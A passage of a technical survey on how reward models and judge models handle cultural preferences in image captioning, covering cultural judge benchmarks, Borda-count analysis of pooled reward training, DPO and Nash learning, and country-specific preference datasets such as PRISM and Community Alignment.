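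Zhang and colleagues trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models, then tested the resulting models on cultural questions. Differences in CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in their performance (r² > 0.6), while scores on M-RewardBench, a translated test, accounted for less than 10%. The two tests differ in subject as well as translation, since M-RewardBench covers general abilities and CARB covers culture, like the final tests. Even so, a developer would have learned little from a reward model's M-RewardBench score about how that model would affect cultural answers.

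Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the scores depend on cultural facts or on surface features. For 100 answers each from Arabic, Chinese and Spanish material, they changed the central cultural fact but kept the name of the culture. In other versions they kept the fact but removed the culture's name, rephrased the sentence or changed the language. A good judge's scores should change much more when the fact changes than when only the surface does. This was true of three of the ten models, which were among the highest scorers on CARB. The other seven models' scores changed more in response to the surface changes.

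A caption judge with this weakness might reward the words "a traditional Japanese festival" and fail to detect when a caption named the wrong festival. Training on its scores would then push captioning models to add cultural labels whether or not they were informative. Karamolegkou and colleagues had already seen this kind of padding when they prompted models for cultural awareness.

To reduce judges' reliance on surface cues, Zhang and colleagues trained them to write their own cultural criteria before choosing an answer. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, this raised a small Qwen model's score from 62.6% to 78.8%. Most of the gain may come from the training data, because an existing method reached 75.5% when they retrained it on comparable data. Because the judge writes the criteria itself, someone from the culture would still need to check that they match what readers there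 want.

ExCAM (Leiter, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a newer tool that identifies and explains cultural errors. Its training data comes from nine collections of cultural questions and texts, and a language model inserted errors into many of the examples. On a test set with equal numbers of correct and faulty examples, ExCAM was right about 80% of the time, more than 10% better than GPT-5. It has no access to images, so it could flag a false claim about a custom in a caption, but not a caption that names the wrong festival for the photograph.

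ExCAM also treats some minority opinions as errors. In one example, a model has to answer a survey question as a person from Malaysia would. Malaysians' most common answer was "Not too well", so ExCAM marks "Not well at all" as wrong, although some Malaysians presumably chose it. If a caption judge worked this way and 55% of a country's readers wanted festivals named, it would mark a caption wrong for leaving out the name, even though the other 45% did not want the name included.

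*MENLO* (2025) uses people's judgements of answers in 47 language varieties, rather than translated verdicts or survey majorities, and contains 6,423 preference pairs. Judge models did better when given detailed criteria, but still worse than human annotators. The pairs contain only text, and the judgements are about whether an answer reads as if a native speaker wrote it. An answer can meet that standard and still describe a picture in a way that local readers dislike.

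### Judges that see images

A judge can't apply a local norm without information about which readers a caption is for. In MM-JudgeBench, the only clue is the language of the text, whereas *Pluralis v0.1* gives the judge the image, the target locale and criteria for cultural compliance. The judge can then apply different standards to the same answer in different locales, but developers still need local people to check its verdicts.

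*Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens* (2026) reports such a check for captions about Bengali culture. Two native speakers with relevant degrees reviewed the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Flash and gave it about 91 or 92 points out of 100. Correct verdicts were worth 50 points, and consistent reasoning and clear explanations were worth the rest. Since the judge lost fewer than 10 points overall, it must have earned at least 40 of the 50 for correct verdicts. This is encouraging evidence that a model can assess Bengali captions, though two experts can't represent the preferences of all Bengali speakers.

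Agreement among judge models is much weaker evidence. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) had people and three judge models compare 60 pairs of generated images for how strongly they expressed a value. The judges agreed with each other 74% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 54% of the time. But the best judge's agreement with the human majority was only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human majority rated half of the pairs "about the same", while the judges' majority did so for only five of the 60. If caption judges behave similarly, they may confidently rank one description above another when readers consider the two equally good.

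Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test of how judges handle a cultural disagreement. Six models, three from American developers and three from Chinese, rated the images that American and Chinese annotators had disagreed about. On a five-point scale, the models' ratings of Chinese images differed on average by 1.83 points from the American ratings and by 0.94 from the Chinese ones. For American images, the models were slightly closer to the American ratings (0.87 against 1.10).

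The models rarely gave the two lowest ratings, which helps explain the result for Chinese images. The Chinese annotators were usually the more generous group on the disputed items, so a judge that avoids low ratings will tend to agree with them. Even when Lee and colleagues told the models to answer as Americans, five of the six stayed closer to the Chinese ratings on Chinese images. Showing the models five examples of human ratings made them lean slightly more toward the Chinese ratings, even when the examples came from Americans. The developer's country made little difference.

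These judges rated scenes, not descriptions, but the results suggest that naming a country in the prompt may not be enough to adapt a caption judge to that country. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately. In their example, a judge's ratings correlate at 0.50 with American ratings and 0.10 with Chinese ones. A developer who saw only the average, 0.30, would not know that the judge was nearly useless for predicting the Chinese group's ratings.

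## What a single reward model learns when two communities disagree

Reporting a judge's results separately for each group shows a developer which group the judge fails. Training one reward model on both groups' choices creates another problem, because the model must combine conflicting choices into a single score for each caption.

Suppose raters compare two accurate captions of the Gion festival photograph. The focal caption, F, is "A young woman in a blue robe smiles and holds a fan." The context caption, C, is "Crowds fill a narrow street around a tall wooden float." Raters from one community make 70% of the comparisons and choose F 80% of the time. Raters from a second community make the other 30% and choose F only 20% of the time. F's share of all the choices is

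0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

The Bradley–Terry formula fits this share best when F scores ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.49, higher than C. Reinforcement learning then amplifies the preference. With the same penalty as in the earlier example (β = 0.1), a captioning model that initially wrote both captions equally often would end up writing F more than 99% of the time for readers in both communities.

A reward model that also receives the rater's community learns that F scores 1.39 points above C for the first community and 1.39 points below it for the second, since ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Its predictions match 80% of the choices, compared with 62% for the pooled model. A developer who saw only the 62% might blame careless raters, although each community chooses fairly consistently.

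The model doesn't always learn the preference of the community that supplied more comparisons. If that community's raters chose F 55% of the time and the other community's raters chose it 10% of the time, F's overall share would be 41.5% and the model would favour C. A community has more influence if its raters agree with one another, or if the developer buys more comparisons from them. The number of people who will read the captions has no effect.

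### Reward training as a vote

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's community. It proves that when there is hidden context, standard reward training ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that a rater prefers an option to the others.

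With two captions, the Borda winner is also the majority's choice, but with three it may not be. Suppose we add a third caption, L, "Paper lanterns hang above the street," and 55% of raters rank the captions F, C, L while 45% rank them C, L, F.

| Caption | Preferred to F | Preferred to C | Preferred to L | Borda count | Best-fitting reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0 |
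| C | 45% | | 100% | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| L | 45% | 0% | | 0.225 | −0.99 |

C has the highest Borda count, so training favours it, although a majority prefers F. Without L, F would win by 55% to 45%. Adding a caption that nobody ranks first changes the winner. (Siththaranjan and colleagues divide by the number of all the options, including the one they are scoring, which changes the counts but not their order.)

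The reward scores imply that 63% of raters prefer C to F, but only 45% do, because a single score for each caption can't fit all three comparisons. The best fit matches each caption's average share of wins, but not its share in each comparison. For C, the predicted shares are 63% against F and 82% against L, while the actual shares are 45% and 100%. Both pairs average 72.5%. A caption with a higher score has a better predicted chance against any given opponent, so ranking captions by score gives the same order as ranking them by average share of wins.

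*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation behind this result to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. In its version of the theorem, an opponent counts more if it appears in more comparisons. In the example, C overtakes F once L makes up more than a tenth of the captions raters see, so the way the developer samples captions can determine the winner, as it can in real data.

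Near-duplicates have a similar effect, because several rewordings of L would also help C. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to captions with many close neighbours, but someone still has to define "close". Readers may disagree about whether the difference between "a woman" and "a young woman" is important.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every caption any score. Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that raters see only a sample of an endless set of possible texts, and that the model must also score texts nobody has rated. Even basic guarantees can then fail. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model, which scores every answer from the same fixed features, can rank the answer every rater prefers below the alternative. The Borda count is therefore a good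 guide to what training tends to favour, but it does not predict the result exactly.

### Compromise, strength of feeling and strategy

One argument for letting C win is that no rater ranks it last, while 45% rank F last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours widely acceptable options over ones that divide people. Critics complain that this gives bland options an advantage. A caption that mentions a little of everything might do well for the same reason.

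The Borda count also ignores how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on US college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on users' choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which slightly helps most users and badly harms the few who need the money. Similarly, leaving out the name "Gion" might matter little to most readers but prevent someone searching an archive from finding the photograph. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone, however many, can't always reveal which option has the greatest average benefit.

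Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 55% who prefer F claimed to rank L above C, the Borda counts would be 0.55 for F, 0.50 for L and 0.45 for C, and F would win. Dai and Fleisig consider strategic voting a less pressing concern for reward models than for elections, because there are so many possible answers. An individual crowd worker would gain little from it, but it might benefit an organised group that cared how captions named its members.

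### Other ways to count the same choices

Many developers collect several raters' choices for each pair and keep only the majority choice. Halpern and colleagues note that reward training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. F beats both C and L by 55% to 45%, so it would now win. Discarding the minority choices can therefore change which caption the model learns to write.

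Nash learning from human feedback does not use scores. It trains a model to write answers that raters would, on average, prefer to any rival model's at least half the time. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the trained model would also always choose F. If no caption beat all the others, it would vary its choice.

Such a deadlock arises if three equally large communities rank the captions F, C, L, then C, L, F, and then L, F, C. Two thirds of raters prefer F to C, two thirds prefer C to L, and two thirds prefer L to F. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a cycle like this to show that some pooled preferences fit no set of scores. To match each majority, a reward model would have to score the preferred caption ln 2, or 0.69, above the other, but the three gaps around the cycle must add up to zero. The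 best a reward model can do is give all three captions the same score.

Dong and colleagues also prove that these conflicts can increase when a reward model makes finer distinctions between answers. A model that can't tell polite Japanese verbs from plain ones scores them equally, but a more sensitive model has to rank them, and its raters' choices may be inconsistent. In tests with ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

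The result also depends on the starting model. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) studies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO multiplies an answer's original probability by a factor that depends on its Bradley–Terry score. With the scores in the table and β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of C over F by about 200. But if the starting model wrote F 1,000 times as often as C, the trained model would still write F about five times as often. A model could therefore keep a tendency it learned from mostly English captions, even after training on preferences against it.

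Holliday and colleagues prove that under Nash learning with a weak enough penalty, extra support for an answer can make that answer less likely. DPO avoids this fault but breaks two rules about adding voters that a probabilistic form of the Borda count satisfies, so choosing between Nash learning and DPO involves a trade-off.

### One model with several rankings

The conflict between F and C arises because the reward model gives each caption the same score for every reader. A single model can avoid this if its input includes the audience as well as the image, request and caption. It can then rank F first for one community and C first for the other.

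When communities use different languages, the caption can supply this information. A Japanese caption and its English translation are different texts, so a reward model can give each a different rank among captions in its own language. But it needs enough native Japanese judgements to learn the difference, because judgements translated from English would not contain it.

In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model for 19 cultures. Given a culture, a social situation, a question and an answer, the model scores how appropriate the answer is in that culture. On their own test, the answers it picked from sets of 16 averaged 3.92 out of 5, compared with 3.83 for the best general reward model, which is over 17 times as large, and 3.60 for random picks. On a second test, all seven general reward models did worse than random picking.

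These results suggest that one scoring function can represent several norms and that a general one may serve some cultures poorly. But Yuan and colleagues worked only with text. A language model that could see a written statement of each norm graded both the training answers and the answers on their own test. Its grades agreed with human annotators' grades about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The reward model learned to recognise documented customs, which is easier than learning what readers in 19 cultures would prefer when both answers are appropriate.

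A model can also infer the local standard before it judges. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained one to write cultural criteria first. A developer can inspect those criteria, whereas a single number doesn't explain a ranking.

### Readers whom a label misplaces

Language doesn't identify an audience when two communities share it. In the experiment by Otterbacher and colleagues, all the workers wrote in English, but workers in the United States had 20% lower odds of including a subjective judgement than workers in India. The difference is modest, but if the two groups' preferences differed in the same way, a reward model given only the language would have to average them.

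Adding the country helps only people whose background matches where they live. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) studied people in India and the United States writing in English with AI suggestions. Because current residence was not enough to identify someone's culture, the researchers kept only the 118 participants who had always lived in the country where they were born. That restriction makes sense for comparing cultures, but a captioning system can't exclude migrants.

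Bilingual people are harder still to classify, because the same person may want different descriptions in different languages. Even a correct community label describes only a tendency, since raters in the hypothetical case go against their community's preference in one choice out of five.

### Serving both communities

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, separates the question of how a model should respond to disagreement from the question of whose judgements define success. The answers to both affect the result in the hypothetical case of F and C. The table gives the share of choices that match the caption the reader receives.

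| What the captioning model writes | First community | Second community | All choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always F | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| F 62% of the time, C 38% | 57% | 43% | 53% |
| F and C equally often | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| F for the first community, C for the second | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Without information about the reader, always writing F gives the best overall result but the worst result for the second community. Varying the caption in proportion to pooled preferences helps the second community but hurts the first. Halpern and colleagues suggest that this kind of variety is most valuable in creative work. It is less useful for a caption, which a reader may see only once. Writing F and C equally often does the most for the worse-served community, but it gives every reader only an even chance of getting the caption they prefer. Improving the result for both communities requires some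 information about the reader.

Some of the disagreement may disappear if the communities share a standard of accuracy. A developer can then pool judgements about errors while keeping judgements about emphasis separate. This makes better use of scarce local raters, but it can't be used to choose between F and C, because both are accurate.

A setting could also let readers choose whether captions describe people or surroundings first. The system then wouldn't have to guess anyone's culture, and the setting would work for migrants and bilingual people. But a blind reader may not know what a caption has left out, and many people never change a default. The text a web page supplies for an image also has to serve every visitor.

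Another possibility is to give both descriptions. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) draws on the philosophers Isaiah Berlin, Bernard Williams and John Rawls to argue that genuine conflicts of values should be visible, not hidden. That argument concerns deliberation about serious matters, and few readers would want a debate about whether to begin with the fan or the float. Often one sentence can mention both, though this makes the caption longer.

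Developers can train a separate reward model for each group, or sort raters by their choices when they don't know the groups. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) proves that when a group's rankings are replaced with just two, those two cannot always reflect the group's split on every pair of options in proportion, even if the group has only four people. The problem disappears if preferences are "single-peaked", meaning that the options lie along one line and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. F, C and L could lie on a line from the woman to her surroundings, but real captions also differ in length, names and politeness, so one line is unlikely to be enough.

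*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) is more flexible because it lets people weight a few shared reward components differently. For captions, the components might include detail about people, detail about the setting, and brevity. When one caption must serve everyone, an explicit voting rule combines the individual preferences. People can at least see and challenge that rule, unlike a Borda count that arises from the training formula.

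A developer could also give small groups more weight. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) considers which feedback to collect on a limited budget. It shows that maximising the average benefit can leave a group below an acceptable minimum even when the budget could meet every group's minimum, and that suitable weights can correct this. The weights work when the groups' needs are compatible. If one community needs the words on a sign and another wants a short caption, a short caption that includes those words satisfies both. With F and C, weighting the two communities equally only reduces the score gap to zero.

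Protecting a group also requires better data. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per rater can't distinguish a group of indifferent raters from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Under some assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough. For existing data, Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a partial solution, which is to train a reward model to estimate a range of scores for each answer. When they mixed choices based on helpfulness with choices based on harmlessness, the answers themselves explained a 0.53 share of the variation, down from 0.89 and 0.77 for the two sets alone. The same method might show that raters disagree about a caption, but not which communities they come from.

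### When to defer to local norms

There is a strong case for deferring to readers on many features of a caption. No fact about the photograph determines whether the woman or the street should come first, or how formal the verbs should be, and the readers are the ones who use the caption. Ignoring their preferences wouldn't make the caption neutral, since it would then reflect the habits of whoever supplied most of the model's training data.

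But deferring to raters differs from deferring to a community. Raters are the people a developer managed to hire, and they usually don't include the people in the photographs. A majority of raters can also overrule other local readers. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, proposes minimum requirements that a system must never violate, with wide room for differences beyond them. It acknowledges that these requirements would rule out many preferences that people actually have.

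Biased naming is the hardest case, because communities may agree on it. Otterbacher and colleagues found that workers in India mentioned race, nationality or religion in 62% of their descriptions of Asian women and 30% of those of white women. For workers in the United States, the figures were 62% and 28%. These figures measure what workers wrote, not which descriptions they preferred. But if raters in both countries preferred captions that followed this habit, a reward model would learn it from either group, and pooling the raters or separating them by country would not remove it.

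Some training methods are designed mainly to guard against unusual local preferences. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model for each country but gives a comparison less weight the further a global reward model scores the rejected answer above the chosen one. With the temperature set to 1, a comparison counts only 14% as much if that gap is two points. This reduces the influence of mistakes and extreme views, but also of strong, genuine local preferences. It would not correct a bias that is also present in the global model.

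Word order, length and politeness towards the reader mainly affect readers, so local preferences should usually decide them. Labels for race or gender also affect the person in the picture, and a majority of raters has no right to waive that person's interests. A minimum standard for those labels could require a model that mentions skin tone or ethnicity for some people to do so for everyone in similar circumstances. Communities could still choose whether to mention these traits at all.

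The drawback of equal treatment is that it rules out labels that are informative only when they are unexpected, such as "foreign" for a Japanese reader. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists as unsolved the question of who sets such rules and how others can challenge them. Collecting more comparisons won't answer it, because someone has to decide whose comparisons to collect and which of them the floor overrides.

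## Collecting preferences and training reward models by country

Some researchers have asked people in several countries to judge the same answers. Others have trained reward models on one country's judgements to see whether those models predict that country's choices better than a general model does. The main studies of both kinds use text answers, such as advice and travel tips, so their results apply to image descriptions only by analogy.

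### Fifteen thousand people in five countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by a team mostly at Meta. The team surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The 60 questions were everyday requests, such as who the Normans were or which electronics to buy for a five-year-old niece. Each participant saw 20 of them and chose the answer they preferred from four options for each.

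One of the four was the ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model. The researchers chose the other three to differ in values, with two at opposite ends of a scale and one balanced. For 70% of the questions, they used one of two scales that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to "secular-rational" ones. The second runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and individual autonomy.

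An answer at the traditional or survival end scored 0, a balanced answer scored 0.5 and an answer at the opposite end scored 1. A person's position on each scale was the average score of the answers they chose. In all five countries, people's positions clustered around the middle, but a substantial share fell into each of the four combinations of values. The five distributions were also very similar, although the same scales explain large differences between countries in the World Values Survey. The researchers suggest that the results differ because the survey's questions are about God, abortion and national pride, while their own were about everyday tasks.

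A person's country therefore poorly predicted which values they preferred in an answer, which is evidence against assuming one norm per country. If the same is true of captions, a reward model for France would average the differing preferences of French readers, much as a global model averages everyone's.

Some of the spread within countries is probably chance. Each person saw about seven questions per scale, and the main analysis excludes the questions where they chose the ordinary answer. Americans chose that answer 61% of the time, so the average American's position on each scale depends on about three choices. An average of so few choices varies a lot even among people with identical tastes. But if a country had a strong shared norm, most of its people would have chosen the same kind of answer, and they did not.

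The clearest national difference in the survey is in the omitted choices. People chose the ordinary answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The reason could be values or style, or it could be translation, since the answers were originally in English.

The researchers also had 21 models answer the questions freely, and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the scales. In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Of the people in the study, 59% preferred answers that were more traditional than any model's, more survival-oriented than any model's, or both.

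That comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast. A model's score averages over many more answers than a person's, so the models' scores vary less by chance. The models also date from early 2025 or earlier. In French, Italian and Portuguese they leaned the same way but less strongly, and in Hindi some shifted towards traditional and survival values.

### How ordinary sampling hides preferences

Developers usually produce the answers for raters by running a model several times with some randomness. The answers often differ more in wording than in content. When a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four of GPT-4o's sampled answers began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. A rater who would rather hear "get back to work" could not express that preference by choosing among them.

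Zhang and colleagues instead asked the model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. One of the new answers supported taking a break, another offered to talk through the task, a third suggested trying it for five minutes, and the fourth defended slowing down. Averaged across models, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%.

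To test whether this helps training, they took questions from the conversations in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4o chose the answer in each set that best expressed a particular value, and the researchers trained Llama models on its choices. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. The table shows results for a small Llama model trained with DPO. Each score is how often GPT-4o found that the trained model expressed the value more strongly, so 50% means no change.

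| Value to learn | Ordinary samples from one model | Ordinary samples from 21 models | Deliberately different answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Deliberately different answers from one model did better than samples from 21 models in 31 of 32 cases across all the training methods, values and model sizes. The improvement is large, but GPT-4o both made the choices and graded the results. The experiment therefore shows that training can pick up a preference when the answers differ in the right way, but it doesn't measure how many people have that preference. The prompt asked for answers reflecting different values, and the test measured values, so the same prompt might do less for preferences about length or tone.

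### What the 233,319 comparisons contain

The researchers used this method to collect a public dataset, Community Alignment. Its 3,603 annotators live in the same five countries but are separate from the 15,000 survey participants. Each of the 233,319 comparisons is a choice among four answers, and 66% are in languages other than English. At the start of a conversation, three of the answers were deliberately different and one was ordinary, while in later turns all four were deliberately different.

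Annotators had to follow their own opinions instead of a set of rules, and they explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see how much people disagree about the same prompt. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, enough to begin studying individual tastes. With both kinds of information, developers can check whether a difference between countries is large compared with the differences between people within each country.

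The annotators were less representative than the survey participants. They all needed some English because the instructions were in English, and 69% of those in India were men. The researchers identified a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education.

### Giving caption raters a real choice

Suppose a captioning model describes the woman in the Gion festival photograph 95% of the time and the crowded street 5% of the time. A set of four independent samples will include both kinds of caption only about 18.5% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴ − 0.05⁴). In nearly all the other sets, a rater who prefers context has to choose among four descriptions of the woman. If the model never describes the street, adding more raters cannot reveal a preference for that kind of caption.

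Asking for "diverse values" would probably not fix this for captions. A developer would need to request specific differences, such as one caption that begins with the woman, one that begins with the street and one that names the festival. The captions would also need to be equally accurate. A model told to describe the background might invent some of it, and raters who rejected its caption for those errors would seem to dislike context. The mix of captions also matters, because reward training tends to follow the Borda count, which can change when one kind of caption appears more often.

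### Individual and regional differences in PRISM

PRISM contains 8,011 conversations between 21 models and 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries. The researchers encouraged participants to discuss their values and controversial subjects as well as neutral topics. Participants saw up to four models' answers to their opening message and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100. They then continued the conversation with the model they rated highest.

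The models' ranking varied by region. One small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places among those in Africa. But Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking also changed from one random group of 100 participants to another, so shifts of this size could be partly chance. People in different places also brought up different topics, and some models handled certain topics better than others.

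Participants' ratings differed even when they asked the same question, such as whether God exists, which seven religious and seven non-religious people asked. In the American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of receiving the top rating when it appeared with three others, so no single model would be most Americans' first choice, let alone most people's worldwide.

### Reward models for seven countries

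Oh and colleagues used PRISM to test Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO), their method for training a separate reward model for each country. They chose seven countries with more than 20 participants each, leaving out the United States and Britain because they considered those countries' opinions the majority view. About 85% of each country's participants supplied the training data, and the rest supplied the test data.

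SCPO starts with a global reward model and uses it to filter and weight the country's preference pairs. It first removes pairs on which the global model clearly agrees with the local rater. The tuned version keeps a pair only if the global model gives the rater's choice less than a 70% chance of being preferred. SCPO then gives less weight to the pairs on which the model and the rater disagree most. One of the most extreme disagreements involved an answer about slicing a cheesecake that ended in stray computer code.

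The table shows how often each reward model predicted the local raters' choices when training started from an older model, OpenAssistant. The numbers of test pairs, in brackets, are inferred from the published percentages.

| Country (test pairs) | Global model | Tuned on all the country's pairs | Tuned with SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile (462) | 54.54% | 60.03% | 59.89% |
| South Africa (281) | 64.06% | 61.80% | 64.17% |
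| New Zealand (359) | 56.55% | 62.58% | 62.30% |
| Australia (411) | 59.61% | 59.93% | 60.26% |
| Mexico (122) | 51.64% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Israel (284) | 63.03% | 65.96% | 67.84% |
| Canada (346) | 60.40% | 63.58% | 66.09% |
| Average | 58.55% | 62.12% | 63.42% |

Ordinary tuning on a country's pairs raised the average by 3.6 points, and SCPO added another 1.3. The same methods barely improved Tülu 3, a newer and larger reward model. Its global version averaged 62.55%, compared with 62.86% after ordinary tuning and 63.01% with the best version of SCPO. The newer global model therefore did about as well as the older model did after training on each country.

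The tests are also small. Another version of SCPO beat ordinary tuning by 6.7 points in Mexico, its largest gain, but that is a difference of only about eight of 122 pairs. If a country had 40 participants, only six would supply its test pairs, and their personal tastes could be mistaken for national ones. The published margins of error reflect variation between training runs, not between raters. The tuned version also has an advantage because its settings are the ones that scored best on these same test pairs.

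SCPO's gains depended on which pairs it kept as well as how many. Pairs selected with the global model gave an average of 63.73%, compared with 60.26% for the same number of pairs chosen at random. But the selected pairs are those the global model did not confidently predict, and disagreement with a global model isn't necessarily cultural.

The final models also still mostly agreed with the global one. On test pairs where local raters had disagreed with the global model, SCPO matched the raters only 28.7% of the time, barely more than ordinary tuning (27.4%). Oh and colleagues deliberately limit how much a country's model can change, so they don't treat a low score on these pairs as a failure. But if a Chilean reader's preference differed from the global model's, the Chilean model would usually get it wrong too.

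A second test compared the reward models' scores with national opinion surveys. On a scale where 100 means identical distributions, SCPO raised the match from about 83 to 92 or 93 for Chile, Mexico and Canada, but slightly lowered it for Australia. The researchers tested only countries where SCPO had done well on PRISM, and they did not report how well the Chilean model matched Canadian opinion. The increase may therefore have come from a general change in how the model spreads its scores.

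The main test lacks this kind of control. If training on Canadian pairs improved predictions for Chile as much as training on Chilean pairs, the benefit would come from practice with PRISM's short answers, not from learning Chilean preferences. The data is also all in English, so it can't show what Chileans or Mexicans prefer to read in Spanish.

### A small reward model for 19 cultures

CRISP, Yuan and colleagues' reward model for 19 cultures, comes in two sizes, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The fairest comparison is with general reward models of the same sizes, built on the same family of language models. When choosing the best of 16 answers, the larger CRISP model scored 0.21 points higher than its general counterpart on the five-point scale, and the smaller one scored 0.27 points higher. These gains are modest, but even the smaller CRISP model slightly outscored a general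 model with 70 billion parameters.

It learned preferences from grades given by a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and people checked the grades on only 100 answers. The social situations came from 1,636 written norms in three existing collections. Yuan and colleagues also found that ordinary model answers were often too alike, so they deliberately generated others of varying quality, much as Meta's team had varied values.

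Some evidence suggests that CRISP learned about culture and not just good manners. The norms in the test did not appear in training. In one example, colleagues in Germany give someone a farewell gift, and the German norm is to open it straight away. CRISP preferred the answer that recommended this, while general reward models preferred a polite answer that suggested opening it later in private.

Training with CRISP raised the score of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, from 3.71 to 3.95 on CRISP's own test, which GPT-5.6 Sol again graded. On an outside test of cultural norms, the model's score hardly changed, from 60.07 to 60.08. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved on both tests, though by only 1.4 points on the outside one.

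These comparisons don't fully separate the effect of culture from that of extra training, because the general reward models were not trained on such situations. A fairer baseline would be a model trained on the same situations with the culture labels shuffled. If it performed nearly as well as CRISP, most of CRISP's advantage would come from training on social dilemmas.

### Local judgements against larger general datasets

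Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) came closer in *CARE* to testing whether local data helps more than a larger amount of general data. They collected 3,490 questions about culture, mainly Chinese, Arab and Japanese, and had native speakers rate answers from 1 to 10. They then trained language models to prefer the highest-rated answer to each question over the lowest-rated one.

Models trained on these judgements showed more cultural awareness than models trained on general preference data. Some of the general datasets were about three times as large as the set of judgements in Arabic and 17 times as large in Japanese, so the quantity of data can't explain the result in those languages. In Chinese the datasets were closer in size.

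The gains over the untrained models varied by model and language. Gemma2-9B, an open model from Google, rose from 6.49 to 6.89 in Chinese, from 5.33 to 5.84 in Arabic and from 5.09 to 5.28 in Japanese. Mistral-7B rose only from 2.34 to 2.35 in Japanese.

CARE differs from the general datasets in both its questions and its raters, so models may have improved because they trained on questions about culture, regardless of who judged the answers. Much of the test, like CARB, measures knowledge, including knowledge of proverbs and of facts that local people take for granted. The ratings also do not represent whole populations, since the main annotators were two Chinese, two Arabic and five Japanese speakers. Additional annotators mostly agreed with them, which suggests that the answers differed more in correctness than in qualities that local readers disagree about.

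Local data was also more useful when Guo and colleagues mixed it with questions about foreign cultures. Average scores on local questions rose from 4.69 to 4.87 in Chinese and from 2.98 to 3.50 in Arabic. A developer with only a few hundred Arabic caption judgements might therefore do better to combine them with judgements from elsewhere, labelling each with its language and country, than to train a separate Arabic model.
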